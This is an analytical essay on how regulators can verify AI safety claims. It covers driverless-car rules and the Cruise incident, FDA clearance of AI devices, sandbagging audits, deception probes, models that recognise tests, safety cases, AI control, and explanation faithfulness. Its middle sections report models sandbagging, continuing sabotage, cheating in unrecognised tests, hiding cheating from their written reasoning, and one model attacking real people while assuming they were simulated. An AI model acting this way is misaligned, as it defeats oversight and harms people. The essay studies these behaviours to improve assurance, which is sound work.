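The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told a UN session that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is sensible given RAND's arithmetic, since no affordable road test could set a pass mark for deaths. But the rules leave a good deal to the official's judgement. They require a system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports, and nobody knows how often such a driver crashes. Police records show which drivers were drunk when they crashed, but not how many miles sober and attentive drivers covered without incident. The crash studies above compare systems with the average driver, who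 is worse. A system could therefore beat every available baseline by a small margin and still fall short of the legal standard, and two authorities might disagree about whether it met that standard.

### How Cruise lost its California permits

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

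Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the taxi's cameras. According to the DMV, the video ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account. *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns* reports that a spokesperson said the company had shared the material proactively and swiftly.

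On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites both the danger of the vehicles and the misrepresentation of safety information. Days later Cruise grounded its entire driverless fleet, which it said was to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

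Pulling over after a collision is normally the right thing to do, but the taxi did it without recognising that someone was trapped underneath. An average such as a crash rate could not have revealed this flaw, because it would count one injury whether the taxi stayed still or dragged her. The DMV needed the details of the incident to see that other Cruise cars might do the same, and Cruise held those details.

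Surveillance after release therefore has its own weakness when it depends on what the company chooses to show, because a company can hide its worst failure more easily than it can fix it. The DMV used its power to punish Cruise, but it found out what had happened only because another agency also knew. A rule requiring complete recordings of every serious crash to go straight to the regulator would make discovery depend less on chance. The company could still tamper with the recordings, but it could not later describe that as an oversight.

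### How the FDA clears AI medical devices

In the United States, medical software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers of the riskiest devices must provide evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the devices are safe and effective. Most other makers can use a route called 510(k) by showing that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions about safety. The FDA can ask for clinical data but often does not. For software that reads scans, a maker typically runs the program on stored images and compares its answers with those of radiologists.

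By the end of 2024 the FDA had authorised about 1,000 AI devices, roughly 97% of them through 510(k), which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The similarity can be fairly distant. In a 2023 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter and colleagues traced cleared AI devices back through the earlier devices used for comparison, and found that more than a third of those they studied went back to a device that used no AI.

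If Downer is right, aviation authorities also judge a new airliner largely by its resemblance to earlier ones, and do so successfully. That comparison is informative because the earlier airliners had flown for millions of hours. The FDA, however, can clear an AI device because it resembles one that went on sale the year before and whose accuracy in hospitals nobody has measured.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had gone through a randomised controlled trial. Some makers may have given the FDA data that they never published, so the FDA may know more about these devices than the doctors choosing between them can.

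Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI medical devices to 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

The study can't establish that clinical trials would have prevented these recalls. Widely used products get more recalls because more people are there to notice the faults, and what the FDA calls a recall can be a software fix that leaves the device on sale. The timing of the recalls is stronger evidence, because a fault that appears within months of release is often one that a modest trial in a few hospitals could have found.

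The true number of faults is probably higher. A hospital will report a scanner that overheats, but if software misses a small tumour, the radiologist may miss it too. When the cancer is found a year later, few people will go back and check the software's output. A low count of reported injuries is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability for an AI diagnostic tool than a low count of crashes is for a car.

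### Change control plans

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. This works poorly for software that improves with more data, because the maker must either wait months for each update or leave the old version in use. The FDA once piloted a program to vet companies in advance instead of each product, but it now relies on a narrower solution.

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. A maker submits its plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without seeking authorisation again. Any change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

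Suppose a company sells software that finds nodules in lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanner models, as long as each new version finds at least 92% of the nodules in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If a version fails, the old one stays in use. The plan would not allow the company to extend the software to children or have it recommend treatment.

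Under the plan, the FDA approves a test in advance instead of judging each version itself, so the plan is only as good as the test. A careless company could keep retraining until a version passed. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is about 64%. The FDA would need to limit the number of attempts or make the company use fresh scans each time.

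Small changes can also add up, and Congress has addressed part of this problem. A competitor seeking clearance based on similarity to a device with a change control plan must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one the maker later modified under the plan.

### When the old version's record stops counting

Driving and medicine both suggest a form of provisional permission, in which a regulator allows limited use, watches what happens and then extends or withdraws permission. But the developer may have replaced the product by the time the results arrive. In a discussion quoted in Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that RAND's calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. That assumption fails when a developer replaces its model every few months.

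How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Waymo's fleet covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. For each kind of harm, the table shows how long it would take to establish with 95% confidence that a new version matches the human rate, if it covered miles at that pace and caused no such harm.

| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | On the whole fleet | On 5% of the fleet |
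|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1–2 days | 4 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks | 17 months |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 16 months | 27 years |

Waymo's cars have some injury crashes, so a realistic test takes longer than the first row suggests, but probably weeks rather than years. A regulator can therefore require separate evidence on injuries for each version, but not on deaths, because a version that lasts three months will be replaced long before there is enough data. A cautious company tries a new version on a small part of its fleet, which exposes fewer people to a bad update but makes the evidence accumulate 20 times more slowly, as the last column shows.

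Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions. It argues that splitting them up would weaken the statistics, that researchers also pool data when they study technologies such as automatic braking, and that its safety case covers each new release. Studies published in 2017, 2024 and 2026 lend this some support. They found 64%, 55% and 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, even as the technology changed a great deal. The methods differ, but the pattern suggests that the company's way of developing and checking new versions has worked repeatedly.

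But pooling crashes across software versions can hide a bad version. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars no better than human drivers, and the whole fleet used it for a week. The cars would have about 15 injury crashes instead of two or three. In the pooled record, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%, too small a change to notice. A weekly count by version would show the problem that week.

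The old record should therefore stop counting as evidence about a particular harm once an update could plausibly have changed how often that harm occurs. Retraining the part of the software that predicts pedestrians' movements is such an update, even if the developer meant only to improve it, but adding a new payment screen is not. After an update like this, a regulator should restart the injury count from zero and keep the old record as evidence that the developer usually gets its updates right. For deaths, the regulator will have to rely on the record pooled across versions, with serious injuries by version as an early warning.

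A regulator can judge a driving system by its record in service because the fleet produces evidence faster than the developer replaces the system. A medical AI device rarely produces enough evidence, so the regulator has to rely mostly on the fixed test in the device's change control plan. A general-purpose chatbot is even harder to assess, because no fixed set of questions covers everything an update might change.

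A regulator can still restart the count for a specific use. Whenever Doctronic replaces its chatbot's underlying model, Utah could have doctors check another 250 patients' renewals in advance, as with the first 250. If Doctronic changed models faster than doctors could check 250 cases, the chatbot would remain under advance review indefinitely, which seems right because nobody would have had time to observe each new version.

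## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous property

A regulator can count injuries after each update to a driving system because injuries are visible. Some of the properties that most worry governments in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, might stay invisible until they caused a disaster. For example, a model might pursue an objective its developer never intended, or be able to help someone build a weapon. A developer that says its model has no such property is making an absence claim. Behavioural evaluation, which tests a model by its outputs and actions, provides much weaker support for absence claims than for claims about what a model can do.

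### Evidence of ability and evidence of absence

A model that fails a test a hundred times may still be able to do the task, because the testers may have given poor instructions, allowed too little time or left out a tool that a determined user would supply. A single success, such as breaking into a test computer, is enough to show that the model has the ability, provided the testers have ruled out luck.

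The model may also have concealed what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to. It had not found them doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

Showing that a model will not do something it can do is harder still, because the tests have to cover the situations it will meet in use. UK AISI tested whether Anthropic models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. The institute still urged caution about these results, because models were getting better at recognising tests and the tests covered only some kinds of bad behaviour. The number of trials also limits what can be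 concluded, since 300 trials without any sabotage would rule out only rates above about 1%.

Developers and evaluators often choose careful wording when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous property. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also says, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, was uncertain whether the next version, Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. These statements seem honest, but an official who has to say yes or no must still decide how much uncertainty to accept.

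### The argument that behavioural tests cannot verify absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments are asking for assurances that current testing can't supply. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Laws and official frameworks increasingly call for reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control, and has only a limited ability to cause catastrophe.
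2. Outside assessors mostly see how a model behaves, along with documents from its developer.
3. A model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. So behavioural tests cannot establish that the property is absent, however well people design them.

Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule requires and the access independent assessors can get. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a developer that runs 10,000 tests and finds no sign of a hidden objective may well be right that there is none, but the tests alone don't give others enough reason to believe it.

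They don't dismiss testing in general, and they sort claims by the evidence each one needs:

| Claim about the model | Behavioural tests | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or robustness is within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| It does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

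The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks a capability, such as the ability to help develop a new weapon. This omission is surprising because Seth and Sankarapu list limits on catastrophic capability among the things governments want shown.

They also coded 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and companies' own safety frameworks, by whether an independent assessor could check the claims involved. Green means assessors can do so routinely, amber means they can do so partly or under special arrangements, and red means they lack the necessary access. Sixteen instruments are amber and three are red, although the text mentions four. The three red instruments are the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and a stricter Californian bill that was vetoed. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution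 has no colour.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this coding involves a good deal of judgement. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text, and of those four, only SB 53 is coded red. They list the same level of access for SB 53 as for South Korea's AI law, yet code the Californian law red and the Korean one amber. Both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company, and want regulators to make more use of interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the coding, as they invite others to do, though it doesn't make the coding wrong.

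### How well the premises hold up

The claim that laws call for evidence of absence is the weakest part of the argument. By Seth and Sankarapu's own account, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to report serious incidents and how they assessed catastrophic risks. They infer that it also calls for evidence of absence, arguing that the reports would mean little without it. The AI Act's requirement that developers assess and mitigate systemic risks can be read the same way.

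Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate. Regulators in other fields often require a careful process because nobody can verify the outcome. A regulator can establish that a developer looked competently for hidden objectives and reported what it found, but the public, or the regulator itself, may mistake this for proof that the model has none.

The claim about access was largely accurate when it was made in May 2026, but it is becoming less so. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to query the model and read its written reasoning. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR has since published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information. Contracts or laws can widen access further, so this part of the gap could close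 without scientific advances.

The claim that a hiding model leaves the same record as a harmless one is true if the model hides perfectly. If it sometimes slips, tests can tell us something. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Let d be the chance that the tests would expose such an objective if it existed, and assume that they never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

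0.05 × (1 − d) / [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95].

| Chance that the tests would expose a hidden objective (d) | Chance that one exists after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

If tests detect a dangerous property in 90% of the models that have it, a clean result is strong evidence that a model lacks it, though not proof. But a clean result doesn't show how high the detection rate is. Longer testing doesn't necessarily help either. Each extra hour of testing a pump gives a fault another chance to appear, but a model that reliably hides its objective during testing will also hide it in the next thousand tests. The assessor needs separate evidence of how well the tests find hidden properties.

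### Testing the auditors

Researchers can get that evidence by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, led by UK AISI. One team prepared five versions of an open model. Two underperformed on certain tests despite being able to do better, and the other three were harmless decoys. A second team had to tell them apart.

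The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three decoys. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some of the decoys also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But a regulator doesn't need that proof to assess how dangerous a model could become. It can require developers to measure capabilities after this kind of training, and can then judge the model on the higher score. There is no equivalent procedure for hidden objectives, so claims that a model lacks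 one are harder to assess than claims that it lacks a capability.

The exercise was difficult because skilled people had designed the models to fool the auditors. A model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it might be easier to catch, especially if it wrote out its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods. Taylor and colleagues also point out that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of planted problems, auditors would have to find about 29 in a row, with harmless models mixed in to expose false alarms. That would be expensive, but a large developer could probably afford it.

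### What a model's internals can reveal

A model's behaviour can be misleading, so an alternative is to look inside the model. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe for deception is trained to detect a pattern in those numbers that accompanies deceptive answers.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. An AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen deceptive response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

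Even a probe this accurate could produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe would flag at least 95 of these, along with about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. It would be a good way to choose which responses a person should read. It would be weaker as evidence that a model is not deceptive, partly because researchers can train a probe only on the kinds of deception they already know about.

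Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind auditing experiment on hidden objectives, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. Teams with interpretability tools did substantially better at uncovering the objective than a team denied access to data. As described, the teams differed in both data and tools, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed. The experiment also included no harmless models for comparison, so it could not show how often the same methods would wrongly report a hidden objective.

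UK AISI's exercise did include decoys, and probes had mixed results. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, which was better than the auditors managed by studying behaviour. But they also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the auditors found the readings hard to interpret and check. Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A probe may therefore pick up something that often accompanies deception, such as an unusual writing style, instead of deception itself.

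Another obstacle is that, according to Seth and Sankarapu, current rules do not give independent assessors the access that both the probe study and the hidden-objectives experiment needed, such as access to the model's weights and activations.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot to find out whether evidence from a model's internals could be good enough for regulators. A developer would make a specific claim and support it with a probe, an experiment showing which parts of the model the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent assessor would try to reproduce all three results in a secure computing environment, judge them against minimum standards set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Agreement between three methods would be harder to fake than a good score on one. Seth and Sankarapu think that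 probes and some smaller experiments are feasible today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not yet practical for frontier models with 405 billion or more.

The pilot would also leave open the hardest question, which is whether a model has a hidden objective. Each claim has to say that the model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing to give detailed help with biological weapons. A model could do that and still have a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say that if such evidence can't be made reproducible, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Governments would be wise to narrow claims about hidden objectives now.

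### Models that recognise tests

Hidden properties are a more serious problem because models often suspect that they are being tested. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

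The 96% figure implies that an assessor can't assume the model believed it was in real use. Good behaviour in such a test is evidence of how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and the assessor needs further evidence that it behaves equally well when it doesn't. However, a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. The figure also comes from a single test, and to interpret it we would need to know how often the model has the same thought when working for real users.

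Researchers have begun to measure whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, with mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

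A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task that invited cheating. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the task measured behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and the researcher calls it "very tentative". But if the result holds more widely, a developer that used only tests that were obviously tests would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

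Anthropic's measurements leave it unclear how much a model's behavior changes when it treats a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

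That gap can leave experts unable to agree on what a good result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests. One explanation is that training had improved the models, and the other is that they knew they were being evaluated. A regulator would want to approve the newer models only if the first explanation were correct.

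A model can also wrongly believe it is being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

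They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to believe the situation isn't real. Regulators can therefore refuse permission because of a bad result without settling what the model believed. But before they grant permission because of a good result, they need some reason to think the model would behave as well outside the test.

### How a safety case combines weak evidence

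No single method can establish that a frontier model is safe, so developers combine several. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each. A safety case, which the UN rules also require from makers of driverless vehicles, combines such evidence in one argument. It shows which conclusion each piece of evidence supports and what would follow if that evidence were wrong.

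Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Simplified, the company argues that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal;
- the misalignment it knows about is likely to do little harm;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
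- misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is likely to do little harm;
- safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned anyway;
- it has considered the right threats, and the risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic concludes that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four kinds of evidence, each of which it says makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The evidence comes from its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to cause problems, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

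Whether the combination is stronger depends on whether the pieces of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned and has three kinds of evidence, all of which look good. Each is three times as likely to look good if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If they are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. If they all depend on one assumption, so that together they provide no more evidence than one of them would, it falls only to about 8%. Aircraft engineers face the same problem when a single design flaw can disable both an engine part and its backup.

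For a frontier model, the weakness most likely to affect both testing and monitoring is concealed ability. A model that was much better at concealment than its developer believed could pass the tests and also evade the monitoring meant to catch what they missed. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. In the worst case, where a model is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its argument then depends largely on the claim that no such misalignment exists, which is itself a claim that the model lacks a dangerous property.

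In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research says a developer must be able to make four claims: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that thorough tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it while the company was using it internally, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it. The claim about detection deserves the closest checking, because a clean record of internal use is informative only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt. A regulator could check this claim by having assessors insert known examples of reasoning about subversion and count how many the monitors catch.

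Developers can partly avoid the question of whether a model has a hidden objective by showing that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model attempted it. Researchers call this control. It is easier to test than the absence of a hidden objective, because experts can attack the safeguards, and a single success proves them inadequate. Seth and Sankarapu object that legal requirements often concern the model itself rather than the arrangements around it. But a regulator's main concern is harm, so evidence that the safeguards work may be more useful to it than an opinion about the model's objectives.

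Control depends heavily on monitoring, which is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for UK AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A developer therefore can't reuse last year's evidence about its safeguards for a more capable model.

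Safety cases also have to change when events contradict them. The system card for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". The change, which Anthropic had already discussed in its August report, reflects greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change, but the earlier rating now looks overconfident. An official would struggle to act on either rating, since no authority has said how low the risk has to be.

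The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that regulators should rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This would work well for faults that cause small accidents before large ones, as faults in driving systems often do, but less well for a model that behaved badly only when the stakes were high, because there might be no small accidents to learn from. For that risk, a regulator could make permission depend on how many planted problems the developer's auditors find and how often outside experts defeat the safeguards. It should treat the developer's statement that a model has no hidden objective as an opinion, and say so in the permit.

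## Transparency: disclosure, documentation and explanation

Most of what outsiders know about an AI system comes from the company that made it. Transparency laws are meant to make companies disclose more. "Transparency" covers three things: telling people that AI is in use, giving an assessor records of how the company built and tested a system, and explaining why the system made a particular decision. A regulator can usually confirm that a company has done each of these, but establishing that the disclosures are true is much harder.

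### Who needs notices, records and explanations

Suppose an employer's software ranks a job applicant's CV near the bottom. If the employer tells her that it used software, she can ask for a person to review her CV. If the employer also explains the ranking, she may be able to correct a mistake, such as a missing qualification. Neither the notice nor the explanation helps her judge whether the software ranks people fairly in general, because that requires results for thousands of applicants and the skill to analyse them. The notice is of little use to an assessor, who needs those results.

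Notices are the easiest of the three to check, since an inspector can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as one. But people may have a reason to withhold them. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who didn't. If the same is true of companies, those that followed a voluntary rule would be trusted less than those that ignored it, which is a good argument for making notices compulsory.

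O'Neill, who wants people to base trust on evidence of trustworthiness, argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that more openness does not necessarily help people judge whom to trust. Openness can make writers evasive, because they know that everyone will read what they write, and she thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did. Openness can also produce a lot of unsorted information, which confuses people who have no means of assessing it. AI developers' reports on new models can exceed 200 pages, and few users will read them.

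One reply is that these documents are for experts. Knowles and Richards, for example, want auditors to examine documentation on the public's behalf. A 200-page report is useful to someone who knows which tests are weak. This answers O'Neill's point about the flood of information, but not her point about evasion. An expert can sort through a long document, but can't tell from the document alone what its authors left out. Those authors have more reason to be evasive if the reader can refuse them permission.

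### Whether explanations improve decisions

Seeing an AI system's reasons may not help people know when to overrule it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 by having people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw an explanation. According to Lumbroso's summary in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint performance of person and AI.

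Explanations don't help when they persuade people to accept an AI's answers regardless of quality. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time and its explanations persuade someone to accept ten more answers in this way, about eight will be right and two wrong. The person gains only if they would have got fewer than eight right on their own.

Simpler models don't necessarily solve the problem. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

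Some kinds of explanation help people more than others. Lumbroso describes follow-up work from 2023 by Valerie Chen and colleagues, in which examples of similar cases improved people's decisions, while showing them which inputs had counted most increased their reliance without improving their decisions. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when they had sources to check or when the explanation contained an inconsistency.

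Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. People seem to check an AI's work when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves.

Most of these participants had little at stake, so doctors or judges might behave differently. Still, the results give a regulator good reason not to count an explanation as a safeguard merely because it exists. The regulator could ask the developer to plant wrong answers in a trial and report how many of them users accept, with and without the explanation. An independent laboratory could repeat the trial.

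### Whether explanations are true to the system

An explanation can sound sensible, and even help its reader, without describing what the system did. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affected a model's output. They replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. Some methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps can't have depended much on the model's training.

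A dishonest developer can design a model to produce misleading explanations. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a decision by feeding the model slightly altered inputs and observing how its output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted real people's risk of reoffending from race alone, but used a harmless feature when it detected the altered inputs. The explanations often named the harmless feature as the most important. Volkswagen's engineers similarly wrote software that behaved differently during emissions tests. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), by Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, also makes this comparison in discussing AI audits.

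Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reflects what led to the answer, researchers ask a question twice, once with a hint added. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint evidently influenced the model, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained models on tasks that could be passed by cheating. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most of the tasks their written reasoning mentioned the cheating in less than 2% of cases.

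These models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without much thought. When METR ran a similar test with hints too complicated to use without working through them, the models nearly always wrote out their reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative about difficult tasks, including many of the dangerous ones. But that could change if models learn to reason more without writing it down, and UK AISI has already found that monitoring is getting harder.

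As with behavioural tests, a regulator can treat a plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning as evidence against the model. The absence of such a plan is only weak evidence in its favour, unless the developer has recently measured how often that model's written reasoning leaves out what influenced it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain their decisions since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to do this. It can't simply say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, and suggests that listing more than four is unlikely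 to help the applicant.

An examiner from a banking regulator can check much of this against the lender's files. The dates show whether the lender sent the notice on time. If the lender gave low income as a reason, the examiner can compare the applicant's income with the incomes of people it approved. If the lender used a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, the examiner can recalculate the reasons.

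The commentary accepts two ways of choosing them. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of payments | 60 | 90 | 75 |
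| Share of credit limit in use | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 45 |

The main reason is the payment record under the first method (a gap of 30 points) and heavy use of credit under the second (a gap of 25 points). Both methods are lawful, and an examiner could verify either result with a calculator.

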